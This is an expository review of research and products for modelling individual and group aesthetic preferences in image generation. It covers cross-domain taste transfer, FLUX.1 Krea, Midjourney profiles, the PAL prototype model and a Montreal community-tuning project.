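If someone's taste in paintings also predicted their taste in clothes, an app could learn about one from the other. Hayashi and colleagues tested this with their ratings of art, fashion and landscapes. They trained personalised models on one kind of picture, including 100 ratings from the person, and tested them on another. The training also used unrated pictures of the new kind to make the two kinds look statistically similar. The table shows rank correlations for the method that worked best on average.

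| Pictures in the test | Generic model for this kind of picture | Personalised model for this kind | Personalised models from the other two kinds (average) | GPT-5.4, with none of the person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Landscapes | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The transferred models averaged 0.28 across the six combinations, about 60% of the 0.47 for personalised models trained on the same kind of picture they were tested on. Hayashi and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that personal taste carries over.

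The 0.28 correlation is weak evidence that personal taste carries over from art to landscapes, because it could come from taste that most people share. If nearly everyone prefers bright, orderly pictures, a model that learns this from art will also have some success with landscapes. GPT-5.4 did about as well with only the picture and personal details such as age and personality scores. The researchers could measure the personal part by using one person's art ratings to predict another person's landscape ratings and seeing how far the correlation falls.

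Higashi found that people who agree about art also tend to agree about fashion and landscapes, which is more direct evidence that some personal taste carries over from one domain to another. It is still unclear how useful this would be to an app.

### Five raters who were hard to predict

Bethi, Jhade and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026). They used ratings that five people had given to 477 paintings, about half of them abstract. For each person and type of painting, they trained a neural network on 140 ratings and tested it on 99 others. Its predictions correlated with the person's ratings at only 0.26 to 0.40, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 when the same kind of network predicted the five people's average ratings. For the beauty of representational paintings, a network trained on the other four people's average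 ratings predicted a person's ratings better than one trained on that person's own (0.39 versus 0.34).

Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individuals' taste isn't feasible with their data and methods, and that doing so would probably take far more ratings per person. But Jadhav and colleagues reached 0.554 for artworks with only 100 ratings and no prior, so a shortage of ratings can't be the whole explanation.

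The network may be part of the reason. It had about 1.2 million adjustable weights, far too many to learn reliably from 140 examples, and no information about how people's tastes usually differ. The choice of pictures probably matters too. LAPIS raters differ mainly in whether they prefer abstract or figurative art, which a model can learn quickly. Bethi and colleagues trained separate models for abstract and representational paintings, so their models couldn't use that preference. The remaining differences in taste may be harder to predict from anyone's ratings. Part of the gap between individuals and the average is also random error, which averaging reduces.

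### People unlike the crowd

A prior learned from the crowd works worst for people who rate photos differently from the crowd. For the 50 least typical PARA raters, Undertone reached 0.524 with 100 ratings, compared with 0.676 for the main group. These raters gained more from their own ratings than others did (0.067 compared with 0.037), but not enough to close the gap. Some of them may have been careless, and no model can predict careless ratings. The larger gain suggests that at least some had steady tastes.

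An unusual taste is easier to predict when other raters share it. A person who prefers abstract art differs from the average LAPIS rater, but many other raters differ in the same way, so the prior allows for that preference and a few ratings are enough to reveal it. Jadhav and colleagues warn that the people served worst are those unlike *any* rater.

This is because the weights of 219 raters can vary around their average in at most 218 independent ways, while Undertone has 391 weights to set. For any other way the weights could vary, Undertone assumes a variance of one millionth. In the landscape example, a person whose taste differed from the crowd's in one of those other ways would need four million ratings to move the estimate halfway from the crowd's view to their own. Adding raters would help only if some of them had tastes similar to that person's.

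This gives developers a different reason to recruit a wide range of raters. Raters with unusual tastes may worsen the fit of an average, but including them in a prior widens the range of tastes that the model can recognise from a few ratings.

### Using personal preferences to generate pictures

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes a profile of a user's taste from a few pictures they liked and disliked. The profile covers art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. The model then scores new pictures against the profile to predict which ones the user will prefer. A developer can also add the profile to a prompt to generate pictures for that user.

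Xu and colleagues had too little data from real people to train this model, so they created 80,000 simulated users. They gave each one a set of likes and dislikes, and used a generator to make pictures with the qualities they liked or disliked. The model chose the right picture out of two for 92% to 97% of simulated users, but for only 65.7% of real users of Pick-a-Pic. The generic PickScore got 67.9%, though it had the advantage of training on Pick-a-Pic.

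Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences. But the labels record individual users' choices, and other researchers have found personal differences in them. Real people may just be less consistent than simulated users with five fixed preferences. Xu and colleagues offer only examples as evidence that the profiles improve generated pictures.

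*Personalize at Test Time* has stronger evidence from the same real users. Its method, PAT, scores each picture on 50 visual scales and gives each user their own weights for those scales. As in Undertone, each user's weights combine a part shared by all users with a personal deviation, which the model keeps small unless the user's choices support a larger one. Among 631 active users, PAT correctly predicted 77% of choices it hadn't seen, compared with about 70% when everyone had the same weights.

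Some of that improvement may come from repeated pictures, because a winning picture in Pick-a-Pic's app could appear in both the training and the test pairs. Putting all the choices for a prompt in either the training set or the test set would remove this problem.

PAT then uses the personal score to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, without retraining it. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture step by step, and different starting noise produces a different picture. PAT adjusts the starting noise 30 times, each time in the direction that raises the personal score. Another method, personalised preference fine-tuning, retrains an image generator to take a summary of the user's past choices as an extra input.

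| Method | Preferred to the ordinary picture |
|---|---|
| PAT | 63.0% |
| Personalised preference fine-tuning | 58.5% |
| Adding a written profile to the prompt | 55.7% |

Each method made ten pictures for each of the 631 users, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. PAT's pictures got about the same general quality scores as the ordinary ones, which suggests PAT wasn't just making pictures everybody would like more.

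But the users never saw the pictures. GPT-5.5 judged the pictures instead, using a profile of each user that it had written from ten of their choices. The percentages therefore measure how well the pictures fit a language model's description of a person. It would be better to ask the users themselves, but an easier check would be to steer the generator with a different user's weights and see whether the advantage disappears.

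Other researchers build the personal information into the generator in different ways. *Premier* (2026) learns a list of numbers for each user, which changes how the generator responds to each part of a prompt. It reports that the usual training method produced similar pictures for different users, because the component added to the generator responded mainly to the prompt. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a language model to write editing instructions for a particular user, drawing on both that user's preferences and other users'.

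## Two products that left the average default: FLUX.1 Krea and Midjourney profiles

Researchers mostly test personalised generators on recorded choices, but companies have to decide what a new customer sees. Krea, a San Francisco company that makes creative tools, replaced the average default with one based on its own team's taste. Midjourney kept a shared default but lets each user build a profile that changes it.

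### What Krea blamed for the "AI look"

Krea and Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX.1 Dev, built FLUX.1 Krea to get rid of the "AI look" of waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bland compositions. Krea released the model's weights on July 31, 2025 (Krea, 2025).

Krea partly blamed aesthetic scorers. In its launch post, quoted in *The rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea reported that the LAION predictor is biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The claim about women is consistent with the caption counts in Taylor and colleagues' audit.

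Another limit is the scorers' resolution. According to *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, a summary of the same post, many scorers are versions of CLIP that work on pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels. A 1,024 by 1,024 picture has about 21 times as many pixels, so shrinking it removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes skin from wax. Tuning with such a scorer may not correct waxy skin, even if every rater would notice it at full size.

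Krea also criticized public preference datasets. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, training on them often led to symmetrical compositions and soft textures.

### From a raw model to one team's taste

Krea thought most open generators already had too much aesthetic tuning to be a good starting point. Black Forest Labs therefore supplied flux-dev-raw, a model with 12 billion weights that had learned from a wide range of pictures but had no built-in "AI look". The images it generated ranged from crude to beautiful.

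Krea argues that this early training should even include bad pictures, as long as the captions describe what is wrong with them. Users often list things they don't want, such as blur or extra fingers, and a generator can avoid blur on request only if it has learned what blur looks like.

Krea then narrowed the range in two stages. It first trained the model on pictures that its team had picked by hand and synthetic pictures from Krea 1, its own closed model. It then applied preference tuning, often in several rounds, based on choices by annotators who knew the model's strengths and weaknesses. Krea calls this deliberate narrowing "mode collapse", a term that usually describes a failure in which a generator makes only a few kinds of picture.

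As a shortcut, the researchers also trained a small classifier to tell AI-generated pictures from others and used it as a reward model, but training directly on good photographs worked more reliably.

Krea says that it needed fewer than a million samples to get good results and that quality mattered more than quantity. That is far fewer than the billions of pictures developers use to train a generator from scratch, but it isn't small for preference data, since Pick-a-Pic's training set is also under a million. The main difference between the two datasets is who made the choices. Krea's figure also leaves out the data used to train flux-dev-raw, from which the model had already learned what most things look like.

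The claim that quality matters more rests on the company's own experience. A stronger test would tune the same raw model on an equal number of ordinary users' choices and compare the results.

### When merging two tastes pleases nobody

Krea objects to pooling data on taste, but not data on anatomy, lettering or how well a picture follows the prompt, because these have right answers. In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A model could easily learn either taste, but Krea argues that the merged preferences are "not biased enough to make either party happy".

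Suppose the two groups are equally large and always vote for their own style. Votes between a fashion photo and a drawing split 50–50, so both get the same score. Under the formula for preference tuning, equal scores leave their shares unchanged. If the shares were equal to begin with, everyone gets the other group's style half the time.

Suppose 60% of each group also prefers a glossy finish to a rough one. This preference doesn't cancel out, so tuning magnifies it. As before, a smaller *b* means stronger tuning.

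| | Fashion photos : drawings | Glossy : rough |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 : 50 | 50 : 50 |
| *b* = 1 | 50 : 50 | 60 : 40 |
| *b* = 0.25 | 50 : 50 | 84 : 16 |
| *b* = 0.1 | 50 : 50 | 98 : 2 |

With hard tuning, the generator still makes both kinds of picture, but nearly all are glossy, even though 40% of each group prefer a rough finish. Strong preferences about style cancel out, so the tuning mostly follows a mild preference about finish. This could be one source of the "AI look", though nobody has shown that it is the main one.

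If the groups are unequal in size, Krea's conclusion no longer holds for both. If fashion lovers are the majority, for example, hard tuning favours fashion photos, which should please them.

The conflict also mostly disappears when a user explicitly asks for a minimalist drawing. It matters for prompts that leave the style open, such as "a cat reading a book". One early user of FLUX.1 Krea argued that this prompt should produce a realistic cat, and that people who want a drawing should ask for one. That rule would work for choosing between photographs and drawings, but it doesn't settle which kind of photograph to make.

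Krea's example also leaves out compromises that both groups like. In the earlier example, group A's favourite was the street photo and group B's was the misty landscape, but both groups gave the sunset a 7. The next table shows how satisfied two equally large groups would be with different products.

| What developers offer | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sunset for everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 |
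| A's favourite for everyone | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| A separate model for each group | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Imposing A's taste on everyone is worse on average than the compromise. It would be the better choice if A made up more than two thirds of the users, or if people liked the compromise less. For example, something halfway between a fashion photo and a minimalist drawing might get only a 5 from each group, and then either group's favourite would have a higher average rating.

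The biggest gain comes from offering more than one model. An opinionated model can be useful even if most people dislike it, as long as its users share its taste and everyone else can easily switch to another model. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts more such models as tuning gets cheaper, including private ones for animation studios.

A team that picks pictures by eye can notice waxy skin and select against it, and can settle questions that a vote would leave at 50–50. But Krea deliberately narrowed its pool of raters, so people with other tastes have to look elsewhere. Tuning hard towards the team's taste can also reduce variety, as tuning towards an average can.

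### How well FLUX.1 Krea works

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* states that people preferred the model to earlier open generators and liked it as much as FLUX1.1 Pro, the company's closed model, but gives no figures. Popularity with people in general is an odd test for a model built to avoid "global" preferences. If most voters do like it, many of them probably dislike the "AI look" too, and Krea's taste may not be so far from the average.

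The best outside evidence is Guo and colleagues' test of unconventional prompts, in which FLUX.1 Krea did best among the FLUX versions. But FLUX.1 Krea started from a rawer model than the others, so we can't tell from the test how much of its success comes from Krea's choice of data.

*The rise of opinionated models* includes a much smaller comparison. Its author had a language model describe three photographs and gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and an OpenAI generator. Detailed prompts made differences in style easier to see than vague ones, which had mostly shown what each generator assumed about the subject. For a photo of a cat on a cabinet, OpenAI's picture followed the description more closely, but the author liked Krea's better. For a portrait, only OpenAI's picture had shiny skin and a heavily blurred background.

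The portrait prompt, however, had asked for "a soft bokeh effect", meaning a blurred background, so OpenAI's generator may have lost points for following it. The comparison used only three prompts and one judge, who knew which generator had made each picture. It illustrates the difference in style but can't establish which generator people would prefer.

Some early users admired the realism of FLUX.1 Krea's pictures, while others thought they still looked AI-generated or preferred those of a rival open model, Wan 2.2. One user tested it informally and found it no better than FLUX.1 Dev at following prompts. Krea replied that it had focused on aesthetics.

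### Krea 2 and the return of variety

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service. Krea says its later model Krea 3 is for editing existing pictures, so the more relevant successor is Krea 2, released in 2026.

*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) argues that people exploring ideas need a range of styles instead of "a single polished default". AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), a summary of a talk by Sangwu Lee, gives the prompt "burning skull" as an example. Krea 2 made four quite different pictures, while OpenAI's generator made four similar orange skulls. Krea chose the example, so it is better evidence of what the company was aiming for than of how often Krea 2 succeeds. Lee accepts that the reliable generator is better for someone who just wants a birthday card.

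To keep more styles in the early training data, the developers used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, not to give high-scoring ones extra weight. A still from an old television screen may score badly as a photograph but have the look someone wants. The developers also tried to remove all AI-generated pictures at this stage, because they had found that even a small proportion biased the output.

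The later stages were still narrow. Lee and colleagues trained separate versions on selected pictures from different visual domains, then merged them into one. Late in training, merging helped less and less because improvements to one version conflicted with improvements to another. These conflicts resemble the problem of pooling different people's tastes, although some may have been technical.

Preference tuning caused a different problem. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains a generator to become more likely to make the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. For example, the chance of making each might start at 2%, then fall to 1% for the preferred picture and 0.1% for the rejected one. The preferred picture is then ten times as likely as the rejected one, which counts as success. But both have become rarer, and the other 2.9 percentage points have gone to pictures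 that no annotator approved. Lee and colleagues saw this happen, along with unwanted fine-grained patterns in the pictures, and changed the method to limit it.

All the human choices for this stage came from people working in-house. The main influence in the final stage was a single reward model for general aesthetics, fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. So Krea 2 still has one aesthetic score for everybody, much like the systems Krea had criticised.

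Much of the variety comes from other parts of the system. A language model expands a short prompt into a detailed description, and developers reward it for descriptions that lead to visually different pictures. When they tried phasing out this reward, the pictures quickly became more alike, so they kept it throughout training. Users can also supply pictures whose style they like, and mix several styles by setting how strongly each picture counts.

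When Krea's founders, Perez and Rodriguez, announced the company's funding in *A New Krea*, they said that coming models would learn each user's taste and improve with use. The controls that Lee and colleagues describe for Krea 2 instead require users to know what they want well enough to put it into words or find an example.

### How Midjourney profiles work

Midjourney introduced personalisation in June 2024. A user is shown pairs of pictures and picks the better one in each. After enough choices, the user can apply the resulting profile to any prompt and set how strongly it affects the pictures.

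Midjourney first asked users for about 200 choices. It later let them start after about 40, although more choices make a profile more stable. Users can also skip the pairs and collect pictures on a mood board. Midjourney later extended personalisation to Niji, its model for anime-style pictures. In version 7, released in April 2025, personalisation was on by default, and new users had to rate pictures first.

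Each profile has a short code that people can share. Someone who adds another person's code to a prompt gets pictures influenced by that person's taste without rating anything.

Midjourney explains the feature by saying that a prompt leaves a lot unsaid, and that its model normally fills the gaps with the combined preferences of its community. Krea objects to much the same kind of default. But "combined" could mean an average, a majority or something else, and the most active members may count for more than the rest, as they did among the Simulacra volunteers.

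Midjourney hasn't disclosed how it turns choices into a profile. It might train a small add-on to the generator's weights for each user, or shift the generator's internal numbers in a fixed direction. It might also start from other users' tastes, as Undertone does, which would help explain how 40 choices could be enough. In that case, a new profile might mostly reflect what is popular. Midjourney could check by showing people unlabeled pictures made with their own profile and with a stranger's.

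### What a choice between two pictures reveals

Critics of pair ranking consider it slow and noisy, and a rough calculation supports them. A choice between two pictures gives at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, and less if the answer is easy to guess. When 95% of people prefer the same picture, one person's choice gives only about 0.29 bits on average.

Random error reduces the information further. Suppose a pair divides people evenly, but a person's choice matches their lasting taste only 80% of the time. Each choice then gives about 0.28 bits of information about that taste, so 200 choices give at most 56 bits and 40 give at most about 11. Eleven bits would be enough to pick one of about 2,000 ready-made profiles, but not to describe an unusual taste in detail.

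A pair may also differ in subject, colour and composition at once, so the choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The person in Goree and colleagues' study who always picked the dogs might end up with a profile that favours soft brown textures. Choosing each new pair based on earlier answers would help, as Ren and colleagues did with individual photos.

A mood board can be more efficient than pairwise choices. Picking one favourite from 1,000 pictures gives up to ten bits of information, so a few well-chosen pictures could contain as much as dozens of pairwise choices. But the user has to find those pictures, and a mood board doesn't record what they dislike.

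Pairwise choices help people who can't describe their taste, because they only have to recognise what they like. But these users may learn little about what the generator can do. Someone who experiments with wording and reference pictures learns how each change affects the image, and can use that knowledge when they want something outside their usual taste. A profile can save time for a person who only wants a good result, but it is less useful to someone who enjoys the search or wants precise control.

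Shared codes may help people explore styles. Each code points to a region of the styles a generator can produce, including styles nobody has a name for. With enough codes, people could describe a new style by its distance from familiar ones, or mix profiles in different proportions.

Mixing profiles can bring back the average, though. If a profile works like a set of scores, an equal mix of group A's and group B's would give the street photo and the landscape a 6 each and the sunset a 7. A user who likes both groups' favourites would do better to make some pictures with each profile than to blend the two.

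### Whose taste a newcomer gets

| | FLUX.1 Krea | Midjourney profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the taste | Krea's team | The user, or whoever made the code they borrow |
| What it costs the user | No ratings, but a 24-gigabyte model to run or a service that hosts it | Dozens or hundreds of choices, or time spent collecting pictures |
| What a newcomer sees | The team's taste | The community's combined preferences, until they apply a profile |
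| How to get a different taste | A different prompt, another model or further training | Another profile or mood board |

FLUX.1 Krea suits people who share the team's taste, since they get pictures they like from the first prompt. People who don't share it can retrain the model, because its weights are public, but few have the skills and equipment. Changing a Midjourney profile is much easier, although users depend on the company to keep the feature working the same way.

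A user who borrows a profile code accepts a taste that somebody else chose, as with FLUX.1 Krea, but can try a different one on the next prompt. This could make rating unnecessary for many newcomers. Midjourney could test this by offering newcomers a dozen very different profiles alongside the community default and counting how many still choose the default after a week.

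## Preference models for groups and communities

A developer can train a separate model for each of several groups, a middle course between Krea's reliance on one team's taste and Midjourney's personal profiles. A group can supply far more ratings than one person.

In the three-photo example, using a separate model for each group raises a person's rating from 7 to 9 if they are matched with the right group, but lowers it to 3 if they are matched with the wrong one. If a share *e* of people are mismatched, the average rating is 9 − 6*e*, which is higher than the 7 from showing everyone the sunset only if *e* is below one third.

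Developers can group people by the communities they have joined, such as a photography forum or a neighbourhood association; by demographics, such as age or education; or by clustering those who rate pictures similarly. The first two methods need no ratings from a newcomer, but members of the same forum or age group may have quite different tastes. Clustering groups people directly by taste but needs some ratings from each person.

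### People as mixtures of a few tastes

Higashi found that tastes in artworks and photos vary gradually. This makes sorting people into separate clusters awkward, because any boundary will separate some people who like nearly the same things. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids boundaries by treating each person's taste as a mixture of a few typical tastes, or prototypes.

One version of their method, PAL-A, places pictures in a space and gives each person an ideal point, the spot where their perfect picture would be. Political scientists have long described voters in a similar way, according to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). The closer a picture is to someone's ideal point, the more they should like it:

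chance of preferring picture 1 to picture 2 = *h*(*d*₂² − *d*₁²)

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the pictures' distances from the ideal point, and *h* turns the difference into a probability, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the prototypes are at *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the person's ideal point is

*a* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

The weights *w* belong to that person. None can be negative, and they add up to 1.

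Suppose the street photo is at −1 on a line, the sunset at 0 and the landscape at 1, with one prototype at each end.

| Weight on the street prototype | Ideal point | Chooses street photo over sunset | Chooses street photo over landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 73% | 98% |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 27% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 2% |

Someone with equal weights has an ideal point exactly at the sunset. This fits a person who likes compromises, but not one who loves street photos and landscapes and finds sunsets dull.

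For generated pictures, the researchers mostly use PAL-B, in which a person's ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype then works like a reward model, and a person's score for a picture is a weighted average:

score = *w*₁ × (score from prototype 1) + … + *w*ₖ × (score from prototype *k*)

PAL learns the prototypes from everyone's choices, and each person's weights from that person's own choices. For a new person, it keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the weights. With two prototypes, it has to learn only one number, because the weights sum to one.

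Chen, Chen and colleagues prove, for a simplified PAL-A, that the number of choices needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than the number of features describing each picture. But the proof requires the number of people to be roughly the square of the number of features, or about a million people for 1,000 features. In simulations with far fewer people, 40 choices from a newcomer were enough to predict their preferences about as well as those of people in the training data. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) found that modelling several tastes could make predictions worse when each person had supplied too few choices.

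### Where the extra prototypes helped

On Pick-a-Pic test pairs that were not in PickScore's training data, PAL predicted 70.0% of choices correctly and PickScore predicted 68.0%. On an older test set, PickScore was slightly ahead, with 71.9% to PAL's 71.1%. PAL takes much less compute to train because it learns about 6 million weights on top of an unchanged CLIP, while PickScore is a retrained CLIP with nearly a billion weights.

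Chen, Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the best earlier model even with one prototype, which gives everybody the same score, so the gain in accuracy doesn't come from modelling different tastes.

They think this is because the raters in such datasets rarely disagree. Chen, Rege and colleagues found 12,487 training pairs in Pick-a-Pic that more than one user had judged, and the users disagreed about only 701 of them. They attribute this to strict instructions, which make raters apply the developers' criteria instead of their own. This explanation fits paid annotators better than Pick-a-Pic's users, who chose between pictures for prompts they had written themselves.

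The shared pairs may also be unusually easy. They make up only about 2% of the training data, and friends and co-workers of Kirstain and colleagues matched the original users' choices 68% of the time. PAT's personal weights did improve predictions for Pick-a-Pic's most active users, so the dataset probably contains some differences in taste that PAL's prototypes didn't capture.

To test PAL on people who clearly disagree, the researchers split 234 active Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups and pretended that one group liked blue tints and the other red. In some pairs they tinted the chosen picture with the group's supposed favourite colour, and in others they gave the rejected picture the opposite tint. With the largest share of tinted pairs, PAL correctly predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single reward model. PAL can evidently find two sharply different groups when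 they exist, but this test can't show that real users form such groups.

The experiments with text show the same contrast between artificial and real preferences. When one artificial group preferred long summaries and another preferred short ones, PAL could use only ten of a newcomer's choices to predict 92% of the rest. Earlier methods, which did not use those ten choices, predicted about 55%. But on real workers' choices between summaries, accuracy was about the same with one prototype (59.3%), five (59.7%) and ten (59.5%).

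PAL also fails for people whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes, much as Undertone does for people unlike any earlier rater. For a person whose ideal point is at −2 in the example, the closest PAL can get is −1. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new users arrive.

### Street scenes judged by Montreal residents

Whereas PAL infers groups from people's choices, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *LIVS*, began with existing communities and asked them what a model should measure. Thirty organisations in Montreal took part, including disability groups, women's centres and a Congolese community centre. The researchers wanted an image generator that could help residents picture changes to their parks, squares and streets.

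The project took two years. Participants looked at photos of public spaces and named 634 things that mattered to them, such as lighting, seating and signs in several languages. They merged these into 35 criteria and then into six: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Residents, architects and computer scientists wrote 440 prompts together, and a language model added about 2,900. Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and the researchers kept the four that looked least alike.

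Eighteen participants then compared pairs of pictures. They judged each pair on three of the six criteria, because judging all six had proved too tiring in a trial. For each criterion, they moved a slider towards the better picture or left it in the middle. The researchers used 35,510 of these comparisons to tune the generator with direct preference optimization, the method that Krea later modified for Krea 2.

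That method needs one winner per pair, so the researchers reduced each person's sliders to a majority vote. If someone leaned slightly towards the left picture for comfort and safety but strongly towards the right one for accessibility, the left picture won. The training therefore merged the six separate values that the community had spent two years working out into one preference. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that this hides conflicts between criteria.

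In 2,200 new comparisons, participants preferred the tuned generator's picture about 700 times, preferred the original's about 300 times, and had no preference around 1,100 times. They therefore chose the tuned generator's picture in about 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

The tuned model did better on comfort and invitingness, which had the most training votes, than on inclusivity and diversity. The researchers take this as a sign that more votes would help. But comfort may be easier to see in a picture than inclusivity, which would explain both the larger number of votes and the better results. Its pictures had clearer paths and more seats, but ramps, tactile paving and multilingual signs appeared only sometimes. In one example, a version tuned for accessibility alone added more stairs.

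*The urban right to AI* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the project, treats the neutral votes and remaining disagreement as evidence that some values are ambiguous or contested. Many neutral votes may instead mean that the two pictures looked similar. Neutral votes were more common for pictures made from the language model's prompts than from residents' prompts, and Mushkani and colleagues suggest that the residents' prompts produced more distinct pictures.

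The results don't show whether the tuned generator reflects Montreal specifically, since people in other cities might also prefer clear paths and plenty of benches. To find out, researchers could tune the same generator on choices from another city and ask residents of both cities to judge the results. They could also include Montrealers who hadn't attended the workshops. Two participants who joined after the group had agreed on its criteria showed no clear preference for the tuned version, but two people are too few to tell whether the workshops shaped the others' judgments.

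### Online communities

*ComPO* (2024) used declared communities to model preferences about text. It trained language models on preferences from Reddit communities in five domains, with the community given as an input. Human and AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of models without that input. This approach lets one model serve many communities and learn what they have in common. *ComPO* leaves open how much data the approach needs and how to handle a new community that has no data.

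There seems to be no published model that learns a separate aesthetic score for each community on a photo-sharing site, although such sites have long had suitable communities. *Personalizing Image Search Results on Flickr* (2007) mentions Flickr groups for close-ups of flowers, for particular colours and for rating submitted pictures.

The nearest example is *Recognizing Image Style* (2013), which collected 80,000 photos from Flickr groups such as "Film Noir Mood" and "Geometry Beauty" and used the groups as labels for visual styles. A model trained on those labels can predict whether a photo looks like film noir, but not which film noir photos the group's members like best.

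Schwarz and colleagues measured what Flickr users liked, but combined everyone's favourites into one score for each photo. Counting only the favourites of a community's members would give a score for that community. Researchers would need to know who favourited each photo and, preferably, who saw it but didn't.

### Education, experience and very small groups

Demographics are convenient because a developer may already know a user's age or education. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025) studied how much demographics matter in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*. They used PARA, a collection of photos, and LAPIS, a collection of artworks, which are two of the few collections that describe their raters in detail.

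The model takes a picture and a description of the people whose ratings it should predict. For one person, the description might specify a woman aged 22 to 25 with a university education. For a group, it gives proportions, such as 60% women and 30% university-educated. The same model can therefore predict an individual's rating or a group's average rating.

The size of the groups used in training affected how well the model predicted individual ratings. When trained on the average of all the ratings for each photo, the model correlated at 0.883 with average ratings but only 0.514 with individual ones. Training it on the averages of randomly chosen groups, from two raters up to everyone who had rated the photo, raised the correlation with individual ratings to 0.650 and barely changed the correlation with average ratings. Small random groups vary more in their make-up, so the model has more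 chance to learn how ratings change with it.

The improvement is smaller when compared with a model that used no personal information, which reached 0.570 for individuals. Adding the descriptions had made predictions worse, and part of the gain from smaller groups only offset this. For artworks, the same change in training raised the correlation from 0.392 to 0.434.

The researchers also trained models on data that left out one group, then used them to predict that group's average ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.486 to 0.835 for photos and from 0.292 to 0.746 for artworks. Predictions remained good when the missing group was men or women, but were worse for some levels of education and of photographic or art experience. Photography experts, art experts and people with only a high-school education rated photos most differently from everyone else. The preprint calls education the main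 factor, while the published abstract lists education, photography experience and art experience without ranking them.

Much of this may come from group size. Photography experts make up only 2% of PARA's data. With about 25 ratings per photo, an expert "average" is usually one person's rating. A generic model's predictions correlate at only 0.57 with individual ratings in PARA, so even if the experts had ordinary tastes, the model would do almost as badly on them as on the worst-predicted group. In LAPIS, people with doctorates make up 1.5% of the data and people with only primary education 0.9%. Splitting by gender gives much larger groups, whose averages are less affected by chance. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues recognise that uneven groups produced some outliers in LAPIS. Repeating the test with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the pattern is due to education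 and experience.

Demographics had weaker effects in other studies. They had no significant effect in Goree and colleagues' study, and no single demographic factor dominated the choices in Montreal. Higashi found that taste profiles barely reflected age or sex, and recommends studying people by profiles estimated from their judgments instead of by self-reported groups. Models that used personal descriptions predicted new people's individual photo ratings about as well as a generic model did, with correlations from 0.448 to 0.590 across the groups.

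Experience is still a more plausible influence than age or gender, because people who study photography learn to notice different things. Existing data are poorly suited to testing this. Only eight of Hayashi and colleagues' 129 raters had any formal education in art, and only one had studied photography or video. A fair test would need equal numbers of experts and beginners, all rating the same pictures.

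### Splitting the ratings without losing accuracy

Smaller groups also make it harder to train a group model. Suppose a photo has *n* ratings, half from each of two groups, and each group's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A group's own average uses only half the ratings, so it has more random error than the combined average. But the combined average is biased for each group by half the difference between the groups' true means. The separate averages are more accurate only if those means differ by more than 2 × 1.4 / √*n*.

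| Ratings per photo | Smallest difference worth modelling separately |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 points |
| 25 | 0.56 points |
| 210 | 0.19 points |

Dividing raters by several traits at once leaves few ratings for each group. PARA's two genders, five age groups and five education levels make 50 combinations, each with an average of half a rating per photo.

Developers can partly pool ratings by starting a group model from everyone's ratings and moving it towards the group's own as evidence builds up, as Undertone does for individuals. A model also learns from many photos at once, so it can learn that a group likes close-ups even if few members have rated any particular close-up. The table therefore understates how well a model can learn differences that follow a simple pattern, but not how well it can learn preferences for single pictures.

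### Disagreement inside a group

Members of a group may disagree too. Suppose 80% of a photography forum's members share group A's taste and the rest share group B's. A model trained on the forum's mean ratings would choose the street photo, and ratings from the 20% who share group B's taste would drop from 7 to 3.

If only 60% shared A's taste, the same model would choose the sunset, and the forum would gain nothing from having its own model. A model trained on votes between pairs of photos could still choose the street photo, which would serve the group's members less well than the compromise it replaced. This could easily happen with demographic groups, which may be only slightly more alike in taste than people in general.

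Clustering people by their ratings makes the members of each group more alike, though some variation will remain. Developers can check for it by reporting the least satisfied members' satisfaction as well as the group's average. They can also let individuals adjust the group's model as they supply more ratings.

People who belong to several groups need a more flexible model. A Montreal resident might use a wheelchair, have young children and belong to a religious minority, and each could affect what they want from a park. PAL handles overlapping tastes by weighting its prototypes, although someone with two distinct tastes may do better with some pictures from each prototype, as with blended Midjourney profiles.

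### Stereotypes and separate audiences

Choosing pictures by age or gender also risks stereotyping. If most older users liked street photos, an older person who preferred landscapes might keep getting street photos and might not know why. Letting people choose their own group would reduce this problem, as would switching from demographics to their own ratings once they had rated a few pictures.

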